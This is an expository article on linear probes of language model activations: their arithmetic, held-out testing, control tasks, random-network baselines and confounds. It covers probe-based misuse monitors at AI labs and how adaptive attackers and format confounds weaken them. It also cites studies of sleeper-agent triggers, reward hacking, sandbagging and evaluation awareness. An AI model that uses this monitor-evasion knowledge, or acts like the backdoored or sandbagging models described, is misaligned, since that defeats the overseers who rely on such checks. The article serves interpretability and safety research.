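# When a Successful Probe Shows a Stable Internal Variable Across Models and Training Runs

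## What a probe is, and what a claim about a stable variable adds

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful, from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing that input. Researchers use probes to study what information a network holds, and AI companies now use them to monitor deployed models for misuse. A probe's success alone is not enough evidence that the network contains an internal variable for the property, or that other networks and later versions of the same one contain it too, though people often draw these conclusions.

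### Layers, activations and training runs

Most of the networks in question are language models that use the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. In a large model, it has thousands of entries. Activations carry a lot of information about the model's computations, but people cannot interpret the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

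Probes of language models usually read the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, set out the arithmetic. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update is:

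stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The stream after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty attention modules and twenty MLPs have added. A later layer does not necessarily use what an earlier layer added, so a probe can find information in the stream that never affects the output.

The computation depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A training run is one complete training of a model, from random starting weights to a finished set. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different weights, even if the models behave much alike. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. They often fine-tune a finished model,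 training it further on new data so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. A new seed, a later checkpoint or a round of fine-tuning can each change the activation that a given sentence produces.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest and most common probe is linear. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe predicts that the property is present. To fit a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. Many probes also pass the score through a sigmoid, a function that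 squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the examples.

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A probe gives every entry a weight because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries as meaningful. A concept may lie along any direction, so there may be no single "truth neuron".

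Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. A researcher fits a probe for truth on four sentences, holding out four others, and gets w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.

| Sentence | Label | Use | Activation h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | fitting | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Seven is a prime number. | true | fitting | (3, 2) | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | fitting | (1, 3) | −2 |
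| Seven is an even number. | false | fitting | (0, 1) | −2 |
| Whales are mammals. | true | held out | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Gold is a metal. | true | held out | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Whales are fish. | false | held out | (0, 2) | −3 |
| Gold is a gas. | false | held out | (2, 2.5) | 0.5 |

The score in the top row is 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2. The probe classifies all four fitting sentences correctly. On the held-out sentences, it gets both whale sentences right and both gold sentences wrong, which is no better than chance.

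Held-out testing matters even more in a real model. With 4,000 entries per activation and 1,000 labelled sentences, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only testing on examples left out of the fitting can show whether the probe has found a pattern that holds beyond the examples it was fitted to. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use one set of prompts to fit the probe, a second to choose the threshold and a third to measure errors. No prompt appears in more than one set, and the third set comes from different kinds of traffic.

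Accuracy depends on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The held-out sentences above give four pairs of one true and one false sentence. The true sentence scores higher in every pair except "Gold is a metal" against "Gold is a gas", so the AUROC is 0.75, although the accuracy was 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would increase the accuracy to three out of four without changing the weights.

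A probe with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones, yet its AUROC may be above 0.99. Developers of monitors therefore tend to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first and then measure how much harmful material the probe catches at that rate.

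A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1.5 also classifies the four fitting sentences correctly, but it points in a different direction. The data therefore do not determine a unique "truth direction", even in two dimensions.

### From studying layers to monitoring deployed models

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when Arne Köhn and a group led by Abhijeet Gupta trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for individual words. A year later, Xing Shi and colleagues did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, to find out how much syntax it had learned without having it built in. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes for the intermediate layers of vision models at about the same time. Researchers went on to find many properties that probes could detect. According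 to Belinkov, they took good probe performance as a sign that representations were of high quality, or that information was readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Some also took it to show how the model did its job. Early work largely assumed that the model used the information the probe had found.

More recently, developers have built probes into AI products because a probe reads activations the model has already computed, and so adds very little to the cost of running it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and passes suspicious ones to a slower second stage. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues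 found that their best probes for cyber misuse performed about as well as classifiers that prompt a full Gemini model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Some newer monitors are nonlinear. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries memory from token to token. When set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text.

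### Six premises

None of these figures shows that a model contains a stable variable for harm. Inferring a stable variable from a successful probe requires six premises, and the meaning of the everyday claim "this model represents truth" changes as each premise is added.

1. The target is decodable on held-out data. On this premise alone, the claim means that some weighted sum of the activations separates true from false sentences in a particular test set. The result belongs to a particular probe, model and pair of datasets, as Belinkov stresses. It is also one-sided, since a failed probe may only have been too simple to find what was there.

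2. The success comes from what training put into the activations. A probe can score well because it has memorised its examples, or because the wording gives the answer away and even an untrained network would pass the wording along. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which pair the inputs with random labels, and with probes on untrained networks. If the premise holds, the claim is at last about the trained model.

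3. The probe reads the named concept and not a correlate. "Paris" and "France" turn up together in ordinary text far more often than "Paris" and "Japan" in a statement of location. A probe that read how familiar a sentence sounds could produce exactly the scores in the table. Without this premise, nobody is entitled to the word "truth" in the claim.

4. The model uses what is read. People who say that a model represents truth usually mean that its answers depend on the representation. Since the residual stream can hold information that no later layer reads, decoding cannot settle this, and researchers have to intervene: they change the activation and see whether the output changes.

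5. The counterpart in another model is the same variable. Here "this model represents truth" becomes "language models represent truth". A probe refitted on a second model may reach the same accuracy while reading something else, for instance familiarity where the first probe read truth. Even if both read truth, the two sets of activations have no shared coordinates in which to compare them directly, so the premise needs a stated criterion of sameness.

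6. The variable persists through training. This extends the claim in time, to other checkpoints and to fine-tuned versions. It does not follow from recurrence across models: every finished model might contain the variable and a round of fine-tuning might still remove it. Persistence is also hard to judge from one fixed probe. Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and in that case the variable survives while the old probe loses track of it.

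Published claims often combine several of these premises without distinguishing them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, where an AI agent earns its reward by cheating on a task. The company describes the finding as "a clear internal signal in models that accompanies reward hacking". That description requires only decodability. The word "know" in the title requires at least that the signal concerns cheating itself, rather than some circumstance that tends to go with it, and, on most understandings of knowledge, that the model's behaviour depends on the signal. The plural "models" also raises the question of whether the same signal occurs in each model.

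### A dependable detector and a claim about mechanism

How many of the premises matter depends on what the probe is for. A safety filter has to flag the right inputs, so harmfulness, or something correlated with it, must be decodable on the inputs the filter receives in use. A probe that works only because harmful requests contain telltale words still catches those requests, as long as the correlation holds on those inputs. The filter works regardless of whether the model uses the information or a model trained elsewhere has anything similar. After the model is updated, developers can keep the probe if it still works. Otherwise, they can fit a new one without asking whether the underlying variable is the same.

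The clearest case is a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that Barez and colleagues recount. They studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as a particular year, sets off harmful behaviour. To get the probe's direction, they took the average activation for exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average for exchanges in which it answers "no". None of the fitting data contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probe picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to triggered and untriggered inputs lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That separation helps detection, but it weakens the case that this particular direction is the model's concept of danger.

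Showing that a probe is dependable is also hard, because a held-out score on one kind of traffic is weak evidence about another, and weaker still when somebody is trying to evade detection. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and their improved designs still did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Alfano and colleagues report that the estimated success rate of attacks on Beam fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting every attack flagged by the end of the response as blocked. However, they replayed existing attacks, which gave attackers no chance to adjust to the probe.

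A claim about how models work needs all six premises. A claim about a single model at a single checkpoint doesn't need the last two, but it still requires evidence that the probe reads the named concept and that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues take a similar position. They accept probes for establishing that information is present, for auditing and for suggesting hypotheses, but they don't accept a probe alone as evidence that a model uses a property.

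Two of the best-known interpretability teams have lately moved towards the practical aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) described Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could try to solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, away from a full account of neural network mechanisms and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations. But the same update also lists investigations into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators then need to know what a detector's signal represents and whether it influenced what the model did, not just that the detector fires at the right moments.

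## Whether the success comes from the trained representation

The second premise is that a probe's success comes from what training put into the activations. This premise is false if the probe learned the task by itself from its labelled examples, if the answer is already evident from the input, or if the probe would also succeed on a network with random weights. The last can happen because an untrained network still turns different sentences into different vectors, which a probe can often sort into classes.

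### Counting the labellings a probe can fit

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed how many dimensions a linear probe needs before it can fit any labels at all. Suppose there are n examples, and each activation has d entries. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the examples positive or negative. Assume that the activations are in general position, which means that in any set of d or fewer, no activation is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe without a bias can then fit exactly

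C(n, d) = 2 × [binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, d−1)]

of those labellings without error. Here binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is 0 when b is larger than a.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one example at a time. Each labelling of the first n examples that a probe can fit extends to two labellings if one of its possible boundaries passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that boundary puts the point on either side. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing the boundary through a particular point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings extend to two, and C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). Repeating this step gives the formula.

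A bias counts as one more dimension. In the earlier example, the probe had a bias and was fitted on four sentences whose activations had two entries each, so n = 4 and d = 3. Such a probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two put both sentences about Paris in one class and both sentences about seven in the other.

With 1,600 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the sum counts every subset of 1,599 things, which makes 2¹⁵⁹⁹. Doubling it gives 2¹⁶⁰⁰, the number of possible labellings. The probe can therefore fit every labelling, so a training accuracy of 100% shows nothing about the activations.

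With 8,192 examples, twice the number of dimensions, the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. This fraction falls sharply around that point, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400. For n examples, it equals the probability of getting fewer than 4,096 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Cover's count is an upper limit, because real activations may not be in general position, and the probe can then fit fewer labellings, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. For example, the probe can't give opposite labels to two prompts with identical activations.

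### Held-out data and the choice of layer

Held-out examples solve this problem only if they play no part in building the probe. Researchers break that condition when they fit a probe at every layer and report the layer with the best test score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which carries any signal, and the test set has 100 examples, half of them positive. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

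The remedy is to choose the layer on separate validation data and test once. When examples are scarce, researchers use nested cross-validation. They set aside one part of the data, choose a layer using only the rest, score the resulting probe on the part set aside, and repeat until they have tested on every part. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows, on data with random labels, that selecting input features using all the labels can make a classifier look successful. When the selection took place inside the nested procedure, the classifier got 31 of 60 cases right.

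Omitting nested selection sometimes inflates a probe's score only slightly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes for whether a model's answer is correct, reports an AUROC of 0.905 with nested selection and 0.910 without it for one model, Qwen2-7B. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), scores from the two procedures never differed by more than 0.010. The error can be larger with small datasets and long lists of candidate layers.

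Researchers can check the whole procedure by randomly shuffling the labels among the examples and repeating every step, including the choice of layer, many times. Scores should fall to chance. If they don't, information has leaked from the test data. The spread of the shuffled scores also shows how easily chance could produce the real score. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe that used brain recordings to distinguish two kinds of dementia scored 0.670. Shuffled labels gave an average of 0.517, but with a standard deviation of 0.106, and about one shuffle in ten did as well as the real labels.

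This check cannot measure how much a probe memorises. If each example has its own random label, nothing the probe learns from the training examples helps it on the test examples, so even a probe with unlimited memory scores at chance. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* describes its random-label AUROC of 0.500 as a selectivity control. That result is good evidence against a leak, but a probe that memorised all its training examples could also score 0.500.

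### Control tasks and selectivity

Memorisation does help a probe when training and test examples share parts, as texts share words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this case in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and they matched the frequencies of the random tags to those of the real ones. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task. A probe can solve it only by recognising each word from its activation and remembering the word's tag, so it can only guess the tags of words missing from the training text.

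They then trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real task to get the selectivity. The table shows their results for a linear probe and for two MLPs, each with one hidden layer of a different size.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
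| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes had similar part-of-speech accuracy, but the large MLP could also learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer removed much of this capacity with almost no loss of part-of-speech accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

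Hewitt and Liang also found that the probes made different errors. The large MLP often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspected that the probe itself had combined separate cues for plural and proper noun into one category. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) drew the opposite lesson from the example. They argued that more powerful probes are less likely to mislead because they make fewer errors overall. They also asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising when learning a language involves memorising words.

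The method suits properties of words, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, which include truth and harmfulness. A sentence seldom occurs in both the training and the test set, so there is no natural unit to give a fixed random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends the method to probes that predict a number instead of a category, by giving each short sequence of words a random value.

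### What control-task accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang held that only the probe could learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that assumption by replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones. Accuracy on the control task should have stayed the same if it depended on the probe alone, but it fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for an MLP probe.

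The paper's own method, prompting, fell much further, from 74.48% to 7.66%. It trains vectors that are placed in front of the input and prompt the model to output the label itself, without a separate classifier. By selectivity, it was the worst of the three methods, with 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe. But on the real part-of-speech task with random weights, it reached only 13.14%, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.84% and the MLP 47.89%. Prompting therefore looked like the method least able to learn the task on its own in the random-weight test, but the most able in the control task.

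Control accuracy measures how well a particular probe can recover words from particular activations and attach arbitrary labels to them. If a probe fails at this on the same activations where it succeeds at the real task, then memorising a label for each word cannot explain its success. High control accuracy is harder to interpret, because it may result from activations that make words easy to recognise.

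Comparing selectivity across layers or models is even riskier. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that words are harder to recognise in the second layer. That would raise selectivity even if the second layer represented parts of speech no better than the first.

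### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations show a simple pattern, a good probe lets her compress the labels heavily. But Bob doesn't have her probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

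In the version that is easier to implement, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1, given their activations)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first i blocks.

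Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels, so sending the labels uncompressed takes 1,000 bits. One probe needs 100 examples before it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each correct label. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the remaining 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. A second probe needs 500 examples to become equally good, so its total is about 576 bits. Both may finish with the same accuracy, but the first learned a pattern from far fewer examples.

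The other version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label, given activation)]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to move from α to β, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using weights drawn from β.

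Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data with a large MLP. The table gives the online code in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Accuracy ranked the two tasks incorrectly for 8 of 10 probe designs at this layer, while code length ranked them correctly for all 10. The variational code also pruned unneeded units from the probe during training, leaving 33 to 75 units in each of the probe's last two layers for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random tags.

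They also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. A probe on the first layer had similar accuracy for the trained model (97.8%) and the random one (95.7%), but the online code was much shorter for the trained model (192 kilobits against 294). For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second-layer results depended on the type of code. The online code was shorter for the trained model (55 kilobits against 65), while the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8). Code length therefore depends on how it is measured, as accuracy does, though it was much more stable than accuracy in these experiments.

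### Comparing the probe with the text

One way to check whether a probe's success comes from telltale words is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the activations. This control usually uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight than common ones. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as most linear probes, then learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries four versions of this control when probing for unsafe prompts: single words, words and word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character sequences did best, so they became the baseline.

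The results vary with the target. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts gave an AUROC of 0.904 for toxic language. For sentiment they gave 0.83, against 0.97 for a probe, because a phrase such as "not bad" means something different from its separate words. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses probes to identify the kinds of step a model takes when it reasons in writing. The probes beat the text classifiers overall, but the text classifier did slightly better at identifying one kind of step, breaking a problem into parts, because models introduce this step with stock phrases.

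A harder test uses wording that points to the wrong answer. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1% of the time, while two of the stronger text classifiers scored about 62%.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's success as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats the strongest baseline. This rule is sensible, but the margin depends on how strong a baseline the researchers build. Word counts are a weak baseline. A large language model fine-tuned on the same text might match or beat the probe, and the margin would then disappear without any change in the probed model.

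### What "accessible" information means

Pimentel and colleagues turned this problem into a general objection. They define the information that activations hold about a target as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the target. Let T be the target, S the sentence and R the activations the network computes from S. Their argument has two steps.

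1. Processing cannot add information about the target, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. If different sentences always produce different activations, then it is possible in principle to reconstruct the sentence from the activations. Reconstruction is also a form of processing, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about any target as the sentence does. The second step assumes that different sentences produce different activations, which is a mild assumption because two vectors with hundreds of real-valued entries almost never coincide. The argument doesn't require trained weights, so it also applies to any random network that keeps sentences distinct.

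Pimentel and colleagues consider it a false choice to ask whether the activations contain the information or the probe has learned the task. A probe's errors put a lower limit on the mutual information between the activation R and the probed property T, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest limit. They therefore recommend using the best probe available, however complex. They also propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove information from the activation before it reaches the probe. The gain is I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), where c is the control function.

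They chose a function c that keeps a word's identity but discards its context, and tested BERT, an early transformer, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in only five languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. In Turkish, BERT's measured gain over fastText for parts of speech was −4.2%. A true gain can't be negative, so this figure reflects how hard it was to learn from BERT's activations with limited data.

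The negative gain also shows why mutual information is the wrong quantity for most questions about probes. An encrypted letter holds the same information as the original for anyone able to break the code, but only the original is readable. A network can change how easy the target is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define and study ease of extraction instead. Any such definition must specify a class of probes and a number of labelled examples, because ease of extraction depends on both. Description length is one way to measure it.

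Linear probes are especially relevant here because the modules in a transformer's next layer begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. Information that a linear probe can read is therefore directly available to those modules, though they may not use it. So the second premise should say that training made the target easier to extract than it is from the raw text or an untrained network.

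### Random networks and dead salmons

An untrained network can support a good probe because random weights can preserve the information in the input. For example, a layer might only multiply its input x by a random square matrix A, which almost always has an inverse. If a probe with weights w works on x, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives exactly the same scores on Ax. Real layers are not linear, but a transformer's residual stream also carries the original vectors forward. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained recurrent network, with ELMo's word embeddings as its input, reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer.

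*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such results as symptoms of a wider problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects reports of equally plausible findings from networks with random weights, obtained with most of the field's methods: probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into learned directions), searches for circuits, and maps of which inputs mattered.

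Its first demonstration runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. Many of the main directions of variation in the activations correlate with whether the review is positive, at the conventional 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests removes this artefact. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than a random network produces.

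For those, the paper proposes a test against an explicit alternative, which statisticians call a null model. Researchers run the full analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that randomised networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

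The paper applies the test to three targets, with 100 random copies each time. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third test probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. Here the copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the final layers.

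The sentiment result undermines the common practice of comparing a probe only with guessing, since researchers then credit the model with whatever was already readable in the words. But it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers without reaching significance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also found that sentiment probes on newer models beat word counts by a wide margin.

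What the test measures depends on the choice of null model. Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the experiment on places, tests what the layers above them contribute, and a model could fail that test even if its embeddings encoded a great deal of geography. The paper also lists partly trained checkpoints, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. A rotation is useless as a control for a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way restores every score. It can test only claims that depend on particular entries of the activation, such as the claim that a single neuron represents truth.

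## Which concept the probe has found

The third premise is that the probe detects the named concept and not a correlate. A probe can pass every control described so far and still detect a correlate, because it learns only from labels, and any property that varies with the labels in the fitting data fits them equally well.

### Two concepts, one set of labels

Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 for a sentence people commonly assert and −3 for one they rarely assert. A researcher fits a probe for truth on simple facts and simple errors, where the two properties always agree, and then tests it on sentences where the properties differ.

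| Sentence | True | Commonly asserted | Use | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | fitting | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Gold is a metal. | yes | yes | fitting | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | fitting | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Gold is a gas. | no | no | fitting | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no | test | (1, −3) | −8 |
| Gold is not a gas. | yes | no | test | (1, −3) | −8 |
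| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | no | yes | test | (−1, 3) | 8 |
| Goldfish forget everything within three seconds. | no | yes | test | (−1, 3) | 8 |

A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only truth, and one with weights (0, 1) reads only common assertion. Both classify the fitting sentences perfectly, as does a probe with weights (1, 3), which gives the scores in the table. Testing on additional simple facts would not help to choose between them. The usual fitting methods produce (1, 3) or a multiple of it, because that is the direction from the average activation for false sentences to the average for true ones. Common assertion gets three times the weight of truth because it moves the activations more.

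On the test sentences, this probe scores both falsehoods above both truths, so its AUROC is 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe still detects something systematic, but it is now negatively correlated with the labels.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list other properties that coincide with truth on ordinary datasets, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. They consider truth harder to probe for than most concepts, because researchers can only use sentences they can label with confidence. A dataset can include popular myths, but nobody can label a truth that no expert accepts, so truth and expert acceptance will agree on almost any dataset.

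### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier in 2023. The method fits small neural networks on statements about several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tests them on another topic. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with the 30B LLaMA model, then added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers.

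| Test topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after fitting on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes worked on a topic that was absent from their training data, which is a fairly strict test. But most of them scored below chance on negated statements, as they would if they were detecting how familiar the association between "earth" and "orbits the sun" is. Fitting them on some negated statements did not help much, even though their training data by then also included the plain version of every statement in the test.

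In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that uses no labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose two outputs sum to about 1 without both being near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the probes met these conditions but were only 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect the negation.

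One general objection is that coherence conditions can't single out truth. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as coherent as a probe for "true".

### Format and wording

Confounding is complete when each class comes from its own dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one representing deductive reasoning, one inductive and one abductive (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe trained to identify the benchmark necessarily reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels are the same.

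Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict in the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format. The experiment doesn't show this, because removing what the benchmark predicts amounts to subtracting each benchmark's average activation. All three classes then have the same average, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. A model with three perfectly distinct modes of reasoning would give the same result. Sahoo and colleagues concede that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and length to future work. The study does establish that this common design can't distinguish reasoning from format.

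Research on evaluation awareness, which asks whether models internally distinguish tests from real use, has a similar problem because test questions tend to share a recognisable format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a two-by-two set of datasets and rewritten prompts to reduce the correlation between a prompt's format and whether it is a test. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-form prompts.

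Sometimes the model's prompt or output explicitly states what the probe is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, studies probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In the sandbagging case, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the plan may appear in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out such evidence cut the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

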